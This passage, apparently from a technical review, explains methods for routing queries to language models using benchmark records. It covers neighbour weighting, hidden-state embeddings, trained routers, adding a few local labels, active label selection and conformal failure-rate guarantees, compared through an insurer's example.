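If a model saw benchmark questions and their answers during training, its labels on those questions reflect what it remembers rather than what it can work out. Suppose a model has memorised 20 percent of a benchmark's questions and has a 0.60 chance of answering each of the others correctly. Its recorded accuracy is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. The router would choose it over a model that has memorised nothing and answers 65 percent of the questions correctly, although the second model would do better on the insurer's private questions.

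Memorisation is a particular problem for kNN because it raises a model's chance of answering one exact text correctly without raising it on similar texts. Even very close neighbours can therefore be misleading. If every model had memorised the same questions, the inflated labels would hide real differences between the models instead of creating false ones.

Tests on held-out datasets can miss the problem because those datasets are usually public too. A model that memorised many of the questions in the records may also have memorised many of the test questions. If so, the router's choice looks right in the experiment but fails on questions that were never published.

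There is little direct evidence of how much memorisation affects routers. Lee's coding questions date from January to April 2025, over a year before the study, and most models in the pool could have been trained on them. Lee did not test for exposure and warns that memorisation by some models could produce differences unrelated to ability. Nearly all the questions left over after choosing by task type were coding problems, so some of that remainder may come from memorisation.

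### Labels that go out of date

A model's chance of answering even an identical text correctly can change if the model changes. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, which puts old labels out of date.

Labels can also change without an announced update. Lee's two runs took place within a single day, yet 5 percent of labels differed between them. No labels changed for Gemini 3.7 Flash, while 32 of 294 (11 percent) did for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Among coding questions, 73 of 588 labels changed, compared with one of 588 for maths. A single recorded run is therefore least reliable for coding tasks.

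These figures measure short-term instability. They don't show how quickly records become less useful over months, which would require running the same models on the same questions at longer intervals. The online gateway that Lee used also confirmed only the name of the model that answered, not the version of its weights.

Recorded costs go out of date more visibly. OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent three weeks before Lee recorded the prices, and Claude Sonnet 5's introductory price was due to rise by 50 percent shortly afterwards. An owner who has stored the number of tokens (the pieces of text by which providers charge) in each question and answer can recalculate the costs at the new prices. Outdated correctness labels are more expensive to replace, because somebody has to run the model again and grade its new answers.

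## Changing how neighbours are weighted and how queries are represented

Several groups have tried to improve the neighbour lookup without labels from the new dataset. Some keep the embeddings and change how much each old query counts towards the estimate. Others keep the lookup procedure and change the embeddings, so that a query gets different neighbours. The insurer could use any of these methods with the records it already has, but researchers have tested only some of them on datasets missing from the records.

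### Giving nearer neighbours more weight

Plain kNN gives every neighbour the same weight, however far away it is. Patel, Jali and colleagues (2025), in *ProxRouter*, use weights that shrink with distance:

wᵢ ∝ pᵢ · exp(−dᵢ / τ)

Here dᵢ is the cosine distance to neighbour i, pᵢ is a starting weight, and τ is a positive number that the router's owner chooses. The router scales the weights to add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the neighbours' results. For kNN, all the starting weights are equal. Patel and colleagues set 1/τ to 20, so a neighbour 0.1 farther away than another counts about a seventh as much.

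The table applies this rule to the earlier question about the leaking pipe.

| Neighbour | Distance | Equal weight | ProxRouter weight | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal-weight estimate | | | | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
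| ProxRouter estimate | | | | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

Model C still wins, but the nearest query now supplies most of the evidence. This should reduce bias, because the nearest query is most likely to resemble the new question. Weighting also increases variance. The five weighted neighbours carry about as much information as 2.2 equally weighted ones, so for a model with a true 0.7 chance of answering correctly, the standard error rises from 0.20 to 0.31. The rule therefore needs more neighbours than plain kNN, and Patel and colleagues used 100.

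They derive the weights as the ones that minimise

Σ wᵢ dᵢ + τ · Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ / pᵢ)

The first term is the neighbours' average distance from the query. The second grows as the weights move away from the starting weights, which are meant to give the lowest variance. A very large τ gives plain kNN, and a τ near zero leaves only the nearest neighbour. Patel and colleagues found that an intermediate value usually works best.

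ProxRouter also applies the rule to clusters, averaging over all of them, while the plain cluster router uses only the nearest one. A cluster's starting weight is its number of queries divided by their average distance from its centre, so large, compact clusters count for more.

Only differences in distance affect the weights. If all five neighbours of the leaking-pipe question were 0.5 farther away, the weights would be the same. In the cluster version, a query about equally far from every cluster gets roughly the average over all the records, which favours models that are strong overall and is a sensible fallback for an unfamiliar question. In the kNN version, a query equally far from its 100 neighbours gets their plain average, even if they are all misleading.

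### ProxRouter's tests on unfamiliar datasets

Patel and colleagues used 14 models and ten datasets. Like Li, they scored routers by the area under the accuracy-cost curve, out of 100. The last column of the table shows results for a router whose records also covered the new datasets.

| New datasets | Method | New queries in the records | Plain router | ProxRouter | Router with full records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
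| HellaSwag, MedQA | Clusters | None | 70.7 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| LogiQA, CommonsenseQA, a BIG-Bench Hard logic task | Clusters | None | 63.4 | 66.2 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K, SVAMP (both maths) | kNN | About 25 | 38.6 | 46.6 | 60.8 |

In the two cluster tests, where the new datasets were truly absent, ProxRouter closed 55 and 72 percent of the gap to the router with full records. Scores on familiar datasets barely changed.

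The kNN test was easier in one respect, because the records held about 25 maths questions. With k = 100 and equal weights, about 75 or more of a maths question's neighbours came from other subjects. ProxRouter gave most of the weight to the maths neighbours. Lowering k to 20 might have produced much of the same gain. The insurer has no graded claims questions in its records, so this result doesn't apply to it.

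The maths datasets also had an unusual ranking of models. Llama 3.3 70B was the most accurate model on seven of the ten datasets but scored only 41 percent on GSM8K, against 77 for DeepSeek-Math 7B, 68 for Qwen2 1.5B and 30 for Qwen2 7B. A 1.5-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be better at arithmetic than one nearly fifty times its size, so the prompt or the grading probably explains part of this. A router could not have predicted this ranking from the other datasets.

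Patel and colleagues suggest measuring how much the best models on new tasks overlap with the best models on old ones, and updating the records when the overlap is low. An owner could then see when the router's records are a poor guide to new tasks, but finding the best models on those tasks requires labels.

The table compares routers only with other routers. Torti and colleagues also compared the cluster version of ProxRouter with the best single model, holding out each dataset of RouterBench and SPROUT in turn. Averaged over thirteen cost penalties, ProxRouter scored 0.6764 on RouterBench and 0.7483 on SPROUT, while the single model scored 0.6618 and 0.7575. So although ProxRouter beats plain clustering, it does not reliably beat using no router.

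### Learning the weights from past results

ProxRouter's owner has to choose the weighting formula, whereas *Generalising LLM Routing using Past Performance Retrieval* (Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and Gourru, 2026) trains a small neural network to do the weighting. For each model, the network receives the similarities of the k nearest queries to the new query and the model's scores on those neighbours. An attention step uses these numbers to assign a weight to each neighbour, and a second part of the network uses the result to predict the model's score on the new query.

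They call this a few-shot router. "Few-shot" usually describes a language model that sees worked examples in its prompt, but here no language model reads the past results. The network handles every model's scores in the same way, so adding a model requires running it on the recorded queries but not retraining the network.

Varangot-Reille and colleagues tested the router on five benchmarks, including RouterBench, SPROUT and EmbedLLM. In most settings it was not significantly better than plain kNN with k = 40, which often matched or beat it. Both saved money. On EmbedLLM, for instance, routing matched the best single model at half the cost.

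In the main test, they divided each benchmark into training, validation and test queries, so the records covered every dataset. This matters especially for a learned weighting, because nearly all of a familiar query's neighbours come from its own dataset and are usually relevant. A network trained on such queries has little chance to learn how far to trust neighbours that may be irrelevant, which is what the insurer needs to know.

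### Weighting whole datasets

Torti and colleagues propose a coarser kind of weighting, called Family Adaptation ("family" is their word for a dataset). They train a linear classifier to recognise which known dataset a query comes from. For a query from an unknown dataset, the classifier still gives each known dataset f a probability p(f | x), and the router uses these probabilities as weights:

û(x, m) = Σ p(f | x) · (r̄(f, m) − λ · c̄(f, m)), summed over the known datasets f

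Here r̄(f, m) is model m's average score on dataset f, and c̄(f, m) is its average cost. The router picks the model with the highest û.

Suppose the classifier assigns an insurance question to three known datasets with the probabilities below, and only accuracy counts.

| | Legal multiple-choice | Maths word problems | Open-ended prompts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
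| Model A's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Model B's accuracy | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The router picks model B. If 84 of the question's 100 nearest neighbours came from the legal dataset and 16 from maths, kNN would estimate about 0.75 for A and 0.72 for B and pick A. Held-out queries often have neighbours that come mostly from one dataset, and Family Adaptation lets other datasets influence the choice.

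With the text embeddings unchanged, Family Adaptation averaged 0.7006 on RouterBench's held-out datasets, against 0.6615 for kNN. On SPROUT, it averaged 0.7603, against 0.7529 for kNN. Torti and colleagues removed each held-out dataset from the records before training the classifier.

The classifier's training may explain part of the gain on RouterBench. It gave every dataset equal weight, so the 80 prompts of MT-Bench counted as much as the 14,037 questions of MMLU. MT-Bench was the most informative dataset for GSM8K, but kNN rarely retrieved its prompts.

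The probabilities always add up to 1, even for a query that resembles none of the known datasets. If no mixture of those datasets behaves like insurance questions, the estimate will be wrong whatever the weights. The method also loses some detail on familiar queries, where it effectively looks up the best model for the dataset. On these queries it scored 0.7211 on RouterBench and 0.8093 on SPROUT, slightly below kNN's 0.7282 and 0.8187.

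### Retrieving by a written analysis of difficulty

The remaining repairs change what the router compares. Two queries on the same subject can need different skills, so *VDAR-Router* (Tang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) compares descriptions of those skills instead of the queries. A language model writes a short analysis of how hard the query is and what it requires, covering seven abilities such as reasoning, coding and knowledge retrieval. The router embeds this analysis and finds the 30 old queries with the most similar analyses. It then averages each model's accuracy and cost on them, as kNN does.

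For the leaking-pipe question, the analysis might mention applying an exclusion to a set of facts. Its neighbours could then include logic puzzles or questions about tax rules, which share no vocabulary with insurance. Text embeddings tend to miss such matches.

Tang and colleagues scored the routers by accuracy minus a penalty for cost, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The router scored 48.6 on RouterBench and 42.6 on the LLMRouterBench records. When it retrieved neighbours by the query's own text instead of the analysis, it scored 42.4 and 40.0. This comparison is the fairest measure of what the analysis adds, because everything else stays the same. The separate kNN baseline scored lower, at 34.4 and 38.2, but the comparison with it is not equal because its choices did not change when the weight on cost changed.

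The improvement came from choosing cheaper models. On RouterBench, VDAR-Router was 75.0 percent accurate, compared with 77.2 percent for always using the largest model, but it cost 43 percent less. On LLMRouterBench, it was about one percentage point less accurate and cost 76 percent less.

They also checked whether the analyses retrieve questions of similar difficulty. They estimated each question's difficulty from which models answered it correctly, using a standard statistical model from educational testing. Neighbours found through the analyses were closer in difficulty to the new query than neighbours found through its text.

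Tang and colleagues drew the training and test queries from the same sample, so every test dataset also appeared in the records. The idea should help most with unfamiliar datasets, where subject matter is a poor guide, but these results can't confirm this.

Routing took an average of 1.46 seconds per query, including 1.43 seconds to write the analysis, even with a 2-billion-parameter model. The plain kNN router that Zhao and colleagues timed took about 0.02 seconds. For the insurer's 5,000 questions, the analyses would take about two hours if the model wrote them one at a time, and the model would also have to analyse every benchmark query once. That is a modest amount of computation for a one-off choice, but an extra second and a half per question could annoy a claims handler.

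### Using a language model's hidden state

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The last token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. Torti and colleagues ran each query through the first 21 of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and used the last token's hidden state as the query's embedding. This doesn't require the model to generate an answer. They left the rest of the router unchanged.

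Their text encoder, GTE-Qwen2-7B, is about the same size as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and belongs to an earlier generation of the same model family. The two differ mainly in that GTE learned to place texts with similar meanings close together, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to respond to instructions. The instruct model's hidden state at the last token probably reflects what sort of answer should come next, which may be more useful to a router than the query's subject.

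Using hidden states to represent queries raised kNN's average score on held-out datasets from 0.6615 to 0.7007 on RouterBench and from 0.7529 to 0.7731 on SPROUT. Family Adaptation also improved, to 0.7157 and 0.7767. Of the seven routing rules tested, only one, a clustering router on RouterBench, did worse with hidden states.

Torti and colleagues had picked layer 21 after an early analysis of RouterBench, so the choice could have favoured that benchmark. They therefore repeated the tests with every layer from 15 to 28. kNN beat its text-embedding version at each of these layers on both benchmarks. Family Adaptation also did so on RouterBench, but on SPROUT it did slightly worse than its text-embedding version at layers 15 to 17 and beat it from layer 18 on.

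The gain is concentrated in a few datasets. The score on GSM8K rose by 16 points, and because that dataset is large, it accounts for nearly nine tenths of the gain on RouterBench. With hidden states, most neighbours of GSM8K questions came from MT-Bench and MBPP (a set of programming problems) instead of MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On SPROUT, OpenHermes, a general instruction-following dataset, accounts for about nine tenths of the gain. Scores rose on 11 of the 13 held-out datasets but fell by 3.5 points on MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories. The insurer can't know in advance whether scores on its own questions would rise, as on GSM8K, or fall, as on MuSR.

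### Answer format, correctness and cost

Hidden states match answer formats much better than text embeddings do. The share of a held-out query's neighbours with the same format rose from 76.4 to 99.9 percent on RouterBench and from 58.9 to 90.2 percent on SPROUT.

A control that kept the text embeddings but allowed only neighbours of the same format closed about 92 percent of the gap between text embeddings and hidden states on RouterBench, but only 27 percent on SPROUT. Someone with records like RouterBench's could therefore get most of the benefit of hidden states by labelling each old dataset as multiple-choice or free-form, which takes minutes. On SPROUT the hidden states must carry some other useful information, which Torti and colleagues have not identified.

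They also estimated correctness and cost separately. The table shows kNN's average scores when each estimate comes from one representation or the other.

| Correctness estimates | Cost estimates | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | Text embeddings | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Hidden states | Text embeddings | 0.6754 | 0.7709 |
| Text embeddings | Hidden states | 0.6965 | 0.7560 |
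| Hidden states | Hidden states | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

Better cost estimates alone account for nine tenths of the gain on RouterBench, which fits the change in format, since free-form answers tend to cost more. On SPROUT, nine tenths of the gain comes from better correctness estimates.

Hidden states reduced the squared error in predicted correctness by 13.6 percent on RouterBench and 22.2 percent on SPROUT, and they beat the baseline of predicting each model's average, which text embeddings had failed to do. But much of this improvement came from better estimates of how hard a question is for all the models together, and that can't change a router's choice of model. When Torti and colleagues looked only at how each model differed from the pool's average on a query, the reductions shrank to 5.8 and 2.4 percent.

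### Training a network on prefill activations

A language model's prefill activations are its hidden states while it reads a prompt, before it produces any answer. *LLM Router* uses them in a trained router called SharedTrunkNet. For each model in the pool, the method picks the layer whose hidden states best separate questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong, and compresses that layer's hidden states to between 50 and 300 numbers. A small neural network takes the compressed lists for all the models and outputs each model's probability of answering correctly. The researchers train ten such networks and average the predictions of the best five.

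The model that supplies the hidden states doesn't have to belong to the pool, so an open model can help predict whether a closed one such as GPT-5 will succeed. In the pool of frontier models, the hidden states of Qwen3.5-122B gave the best predictions for every model. Processing the prompts with it added less than 1 percent to the cost of answering the queries.

SharedTrunkNet beat the best single model in all three pools, and by 10.9 points among the frontier models.

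| Pool | Best single model (%) | SharedTrunkNet's gain (points) | kNN's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 65.4 | +10.9 | +5.8 |
| Small models | 71.2 | +4.2 | +2.5 |
| Mixed | 82.2 | +1.2 | −1.9 |

These gains support Lu, Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that routers need more than a text embedding to get past the plateau. But the training and test queries came from the same datasets, and the encoders are recent models that may have seen the public benchmark questions in training. If the encoders' hidden states partly reflect whether a question is familiar, some of the gain would disappear on the insurer's private questions.

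Two further tests used questions that differed from the routers' training data. In the milder one, the routers trained on MMLU-Pro's science and engineering questions and were tested on its humanities and social science questions. SharedTrunkNet remained the most accurate at 88.2 percent, 0.7 points lower than when it trained on all subjects. The paper describes this as the smallest loss among the routers, but in its results kNN and one other router lost only 0.4 points. The test changed the subject of the questions but not their format or source.

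In the harder test, the researchers removed all of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert-written questions, from the training data and tested the routers on 1,225 of its questions.

| Router | Accuracy with the dataset in training (%) | Accuracy with it held out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SharedTrunkNet | 44.3 | 32.9 |
| GraphRouter | 50.0 | 32.9 |
| kNN | 29.8 | 23.4 |

SharedTrunkNet lost 11.4 points, but it was better than the others at separating the questions a model would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. The measure was the probability that a correctly answered question gets a higher score than a wrongly answered one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. SharedTrunkNet averaged 0.64, and the routers that used text embeddings reached at most 0.55.

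That advantage did not lead to better choices than those of GraphRouter, which represents queries and models as a network. Both routers answered exactly 403 questions correctly. This may be a coincidence, but it would also happen if both had sent every question to the same model. A router that falls back on one model whenever questions are unfamiliar does no better than that model on those questions.

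Torti and colleagues compared SharedTrunkNet with their simpler routers on held-out datasets, giving every method the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hidden states and training SharedTrunkNet to predict accuracy minus cost. It averaged 0.6949 on RouterBench, behind kNN and Family Adaptation, and 0.7829 on SPROUT, ahead of both. In this version, the owner has to train a new set of networks for every cost penalty, whereas kNN needs no training. SharedTrunkNet won on one benchmark and lost on the other, and no lead exceeded two points, so there is little reason to choose it over the simpler methods for an unfamiliar dataset.

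### When only accuracy counts

The averages from Torti and colleagues all cover thirteen cost penalties, twelve of which give some weight to price. The next table adds the scores at λ = 0, where price is ignored. Every router in the table was tested on datasets absent from its records, and ProxRouter is the cluster version with a tuned τ.

| Router | RouterBench, accuracy only | RouterBench, average over λ | SPROUT, accuracy only | SPROUT, average over λ |
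|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.7921 | 0.6618 | 0.8445 | 0.7575 |
| Text embeddings, kNN | 0.7900 | 0.6615 | 0.8035 | 0.7529 |
| Text embeddings, ProxRouter | 0.7921 | 0.6764 | 0.7968 | 0.7483 |
| Text embeddings, Family Adaptation | 0.7921 | 0.7006 | 0.8097 | 0.7603 |
| Hidden states, kNN | 0.7854 | 0.7007 | 0.8243 | 0.7731 |
| Hidden states, ProxRouter | 0.7921 | 0.6984 | 0.8195 | 0.7764 |
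| Hidden states, Family Adaptation | 0.7921 | 0.7157 | 0.8163 | 0.7767 |
| SharedTrunkNet | 0.7916 | 0.6949 | 0.8212 | 0.7829 |

None of these changes beats the best single model on accuracy. Four of them tie with it on RouterBench, probably because they always choose it. When only accuracy counts, hidden states raise kNN's score on SPROUT by 2.1 points, but this closes only half of its gap to the best single model. On this evidence, an insurer that wants the most correct answers regardless of price has no reason to use any of these routers.

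On RouterBench, kNN with hidden states beats the single model only once price has enough weight. It trails for every λ up to 10 and leads from 20 to 150. Its largest lead is 17 points, at λ = 75, where an extra cost of 1.3 cents cancels out a correct answer.

Part of that lead comes from the baseline, which was unusually weak at λ = 75 without the held-out dataset. A stricter baseline is the single model chosen on random splits, where the records include every dataset. It averaged 0.6994 on RouterBench. kNN with hidden states matches that score and Family Adaptation with hidden states beats it by 1.6 points, even though neither router had seen the dataset it was tested on. On SPROUT, a single model chosen the same way averaged 0.7868, slightly more than any of the repaired routers.

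## Adding a few labels from the new dataset

The insurer could pay a claims expert to answer a few of its own questions, run every model on them and add the graded results to the benchmark records. Shnitzer and colleagues simulated this on HELM by moving a random share α of the held-out dataset's queries (at most 50) into the records with their labels, in ten random draws. The smoother gets its examples by the same procedure. The test with α = 0 is the label-free test, in which only S3 beat Llama 2 70B.

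At α = 0.05, predictor accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.65, and model choices improved noticeably with all three scores. This took labels for only two queries from each of the eleven smallest datasets, about five from the median dataset and 50 from each of the seven largest.

A few labels can do this much because queries from one dataset usually lie closer to one another than to the rest of the records. If two queries in a dataset of 40 are labelled, they can be two of the five nearest neighbours of every other query, and then make up 40 percent of a model's S1. A model that answers 60 percent of the questions correctly will get both right 36 percent of the time and both wrong 16 percent of the time, so the choice of which two queries to label can by itself move the model's S1 by 40 points. Models tend to fail on the same hard questions, which cancels part of this effect, but Shnitzer and colleagues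 still found a fairly large variance between draws of labelled queries.

### Why S1 overtakes S3

As α grew further, S1 began to choose better models than S3. Shnitzer and colleagues attribute this to calibration. Once most of a query's neighbours come from its own dataset, the share of them that a model answered correctly reliably estimates the model's chance of answering the query correctly, and S1 uses that share directly.

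S1 can be accurate without the predictor being fully calibrated. Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of answering each question in the dataset correctly, and all five neighbours come from that dataset. On 17 percent of the questions, the model will have answered all five neighbours correctly, so the predictor gives 1.0 instead of 0.7. On others it gives too low a value, such as 0.4 or 0.6. These errors cancel in the average, so S1 is still 0.7.

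S3 uses only the yes-or-no votes and an estimate of p, a correction that helps when the neighbours are poor but adds noise when they are good. In the same example, 84 percent of the questions get a yes and the true p is 0.635, which makes S3 0.59. The low value would do no harm if it affected every model alike, but the router estimates p from the dataset distance, and that estimate improved much less than the predictor as α grew. An error of 0.116 in p, the average without labels, would move this model's S3 by 8 points and leave its S1 unchanged.

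### Matching a large model with small ones

Shnitzer and colleagues also restricted the pool to the eleven models with at most 13 billion parameters. The best of these on average, Flan-T5-XXL, scored 0.658 over the 29 datasets, three points below Llama 2 70B. With α = 0.04, or 2 to 40 labelled queries per dataset, the models that S1 and S2 chose from the small pool matched the accuracy of Llama 2 70B. These models were less than a fifth of its size, so a company with many questions to answer could easily save more than the cost of 40 labels.

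This result is more practical than the 0.6-point gain without labels. It is unclear whether the benchmark records contributed much to it, since the labelled queries alone also give information about which small model is best.

### Picking the best model on the sample

To label 50 questions, the insurer has to run all eighteen models on them, which produces 900 answers. It could then ignore the benchmark records and use the model with the most correct answers. Shnitzer and colleagues report no comparison with this approach, so a calculation is needed to estimate how well it would do.

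With 50 labelled questions, the standard error of a model's measured accuracy is 6.5 points if its true accuracy is 0.7. The standard error of the difference between two models is 7.7 points, again assuming that exactly one of them is right on 30 percent of questions (c = 0.3). A model that is truly 5 points better will then come out ahead in about 74 percent of samples of 50 questions, compared with 61 percent of samples of 10, 90 percent of samples of 200 and 98 percent of samples of 500.

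Picking the worse of two models that are 5 points apart lowers accuracy by only 5 points, so the plain sample does better than these percentages suggest. In the HELM pool, the dataset oracle's lead over the average model implies that models' true accuracies on a single dataset have a standard deviation of about 9 points. With this and the sampling error, the normal model behind the winner's-curse formula gives an expected accuracy of about 0.69 for the top scorer on 10 labels and 0.73 on 50. Llama 2 70B scored 0.688, and the label-free router S3 scored 0.694. By this rough estimate, the plain sample matches the router at about 10 labels and is well ahead at 50.

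### When the benchmark records still help

The insurer doesn't have to choose between its sample and the records. Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, use a standard formula for combining them. If a model's average on n local labels is ȳ and the shared evidence predicts an accuracy of π, the combined estimate is

(n · ȳ + τ · π) / (n + τ)

where τ is the number of local labels that the shared evidence is worth. In their method π comes from results on other groups of queries, but the insurer could use each model's benchmark average.

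A reasonable value for τ is c / b², where b is the typical error in predicting the difference between two models on a new dataset from the records. If c is 0.3, the records are worth 120 labels when b is 5 points, 30 when b is 10, and 7 or 8 when b is 20. The insurer can estimate b without new labels by leaving out each benchmark dataset in turn and comparing the predicted differences with the real ones.

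The table shows the error in the difference between two models when b is 10 points.

| Labelled queries | Labels alone (points) | Labels and records (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.7 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 17.3 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 200 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

With two labels, nearly all the information comes from the records, and with 200 the records hardly matter. With 50, using the records helps a little if the insurer has judged b correctly. But if the records are off by 20 points and the insurer still gives them the weight of 30 labels, the combined error is 8.9 points, which is worse than using the 50 labels alone.

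The insurer probably does no worse by borrowing plain averages instead of neighbour estimates, because Torti and colleagues found that kNN with text embeddings did no better on average on held-out datasets than always using the best single model.

An experiment with newer models gave similar results. Lai and Ye (2026), in *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere*, trained a neural network called RouteFM on 1.73 million graded results from four public collections. RouteFM uses each model's results on a few labelled queries to predict which model will do best on the next one, without being given the models' names. Lai and Ye tested it on MMR-Bench, a benchmark of questions with images that was not in its training data. They compared it with a router that uses only the nearest labelled queries and with Context-Mean, which, judging by its name, ranks the models by their average on the labelled queries.

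| Average quality of chosen answers (%) | 8 labels | 16 labels | 32 labels | 64 labels | 40% of each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted kNN | 69.8 | 71.2 | 71.6 | 71.9 | 72.8 |
| Context-Mean | 70.7 | 73.1 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 75.8 |
| RouteFM | 73.2 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 76.1 |

Using records from other benchmarks added 2.6 points with eight labels per model and about half a point with 32 or more. Two of the trained routers scored exactly the same as Context-Mean in every column, which suggests that they also chose the model with the best average.

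The kNN row shows a risk of adding labels to a neighbour lookup. With so few labelled queries, averaging only the nearest ones discards much of the sample. S1 with 50 local labels has a milder form of this problem. Some labelled queries are neighbours of many questions and others of almost none, so its average is noisier than a plain count.

### Choosing which queries to label

Most labels in a random sample don't help decide which of two models is better, because both models are right or both are wrong. If exactly one is right on 30 percent of the questions, only about 15 of 50 random labels help. If the insurer could label 50 questions drawn only from that 30 percent, its chance of correctly ordering two models 5 points apart would rise from 74 to 88 percent, the same as with 167 random labels.

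Nobody knows in advance which questions exactly one model gets right, but the models' answers show where they disagree. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, use this in a method called Select-LLM. It starts with an equal probability that each model is the best. At each step it asks for a label on the query q with the lowest value of

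Σⱼ Σₖ P(j) · P(k) · s(answer of j to q, answer of k to q)

where P(j) is the current probability that model j is the best, and s measures how similar two answers are. The sum is low when the likely winners give different answers. Suppose models A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and s is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. A query on which all three agree scores 1. One on which only C differs scores 0.68, and one on which only A differs scores 0.50, so the expert labels the last of these. The method then raises the probability of each model in proportion to exp(s/τ), where s is now the similarity of its answer to the correct one and τ is a setting unrelated to the label count above.

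Durmazkeser and colleagues tested this on 23 datasets with stored answers from 156 models. To find the best model reliably, Select-LLM needed 15 to 82 percent fewer labels than the strongest rival method on each dataset. But its early choices were riskier than choices based on random labels. On GSM8K, with enough labels for Select-LLM to find the best model in 70 percent of runs, the worst 5 percent of its runs chose a model at least 14.4 percent worse than the best, compared with 2.4 percent for the same number of random labels. An insurer that can get only a few labels may be better off with a random sample.

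The method also needs every model's answer to every query it might select. For the insurer's full set that means 90,000 answers, an expense that routing was supposed to avoid. Selecting from a random pool of 500 questions would reduce the number to 9,000. Because the method picks questions on which the models disagree, the chosen model's score on them is a poor estimate of its accuracy. An insurer that wants to know how often that model will be right still needs labels for some randomly chosen questions.

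*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces CODA, a method for questions with a fixed list of possible answers that also learns which categories each model confuses. CODA uses the models' combined predictions as a first guess at the correct answers, then selects the questions whose labels should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best. Over 26 tasks, it found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half of the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80 percent of the time. If the models share mistakes, as strong language models often do, the first guess will be misleading and CODA will need real labels to correct it.

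The insurer can also save money by running only some of the models on each labelled question. Lai and colleagues choose a few models per query, favouring those that have done well on similar queries and those with few results so far. On the LLMRouterBench records, running two models per query, at a sixth of the full cost, came close to the accuracy of running them all. They calculated how many questions a router must answer before its savings repay the cost of collecting the labels, counting only the cost of running models. Their method needed about 5,300 questions on LLMRouterBench and 42,600 on RouterBench. A kNN router with full labels needed 11,900 on LLMRouterBench and never matched the best single model on RouterBench. All of these routers learned from thousands of queries, a fifth of each benchmark, so a one-off job of 5,000 questions could not repay that much labelling.

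### A limit on the cheap model's failures

Local labels can also support a guarantee. Suppose the insurer wants to send some questions to a cheap model and the rest to an expensive one. Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, count a failure when the cheap model gets a question wrong that the expensive model would have got right. Their method limits the share of failures among the questions sent to the cheap model:

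1. Train a small classifier, the gate, to score how safe each query is for the cheap model, using only the query's embedding.
2. Run both models on a separate set of labelled queries, the calibration set.
3. For each possible threshold, count the calibration queries that score above it and the failures among them.
4. From these two counts, compute the highest failure rate that is still plausible at a chosen confidence level (the Clopper–Pearson upper bound).
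5. Use the lowest threshold at which this bound is no more than the limit L. If there is none, send everything to the expensive model.

If V is the true failure rate among questions sent to the cheap model, the guarantee is

P(V > L) ≤ δ

where δ, the accepted risk of a bad calibration sample, was 0.1 in their tests. Uddin and Bauer tried it with Mixtral 8x7B as the cheap model and GPT-4 as the expensive one. On GSM8K with a limit of 30 percent, the method sent 37 percent of the questions to Mixtral and 28.0 percent of those failed. Choosing the threshold by trial on a validation set sent 60 percent to Mixtral, but 31.7 percent failed, which is over the limit. The results come from a single random split, and one split can't confirm a statement about probabilities. A limit of 30 percent is also generous. About one question in ten overall got a wrong answer from Mixtral that GPT-4 would have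 answered correctly.

Calibration needs few labels. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) set out the underlying method in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. They calculate that if no sampled query fails, 11 labels are enough for a failure-rate limit of 20 percent and 45 for a limit of 5 percent. If some fail, more labels are needed. When 10 percent of the sampled queries fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is 17.8 percent for 50 queries, 15.0 for 100 and 13.3 for 200. Only queries above the threshold count, so a gate that passes 37 percent of the questions needs about 135 labels to get 50 useful ones. *RouteNLP* (2026) uses 500 calibration examples for a related method.

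Training the gate took far more labels, about 4,100 queries on GSM8K. But the guarantee holds for any gate that the owner fixes before looking at the calibration labels. The insurer could therefore build the gate from benchmark records, perhaps with kNN, and use its own labels only for calibration. If the records are misleading, the method will send few or no questions to the cheap model, which reduces the savings but not the accuracy. How good the gate must be depends on how many questions are safe. If 80 percent are safe and the limit is 10 percent, the gate has to let safe questions through at least 2.25 times as often as unsafe ones.

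### Where the guarantee fails

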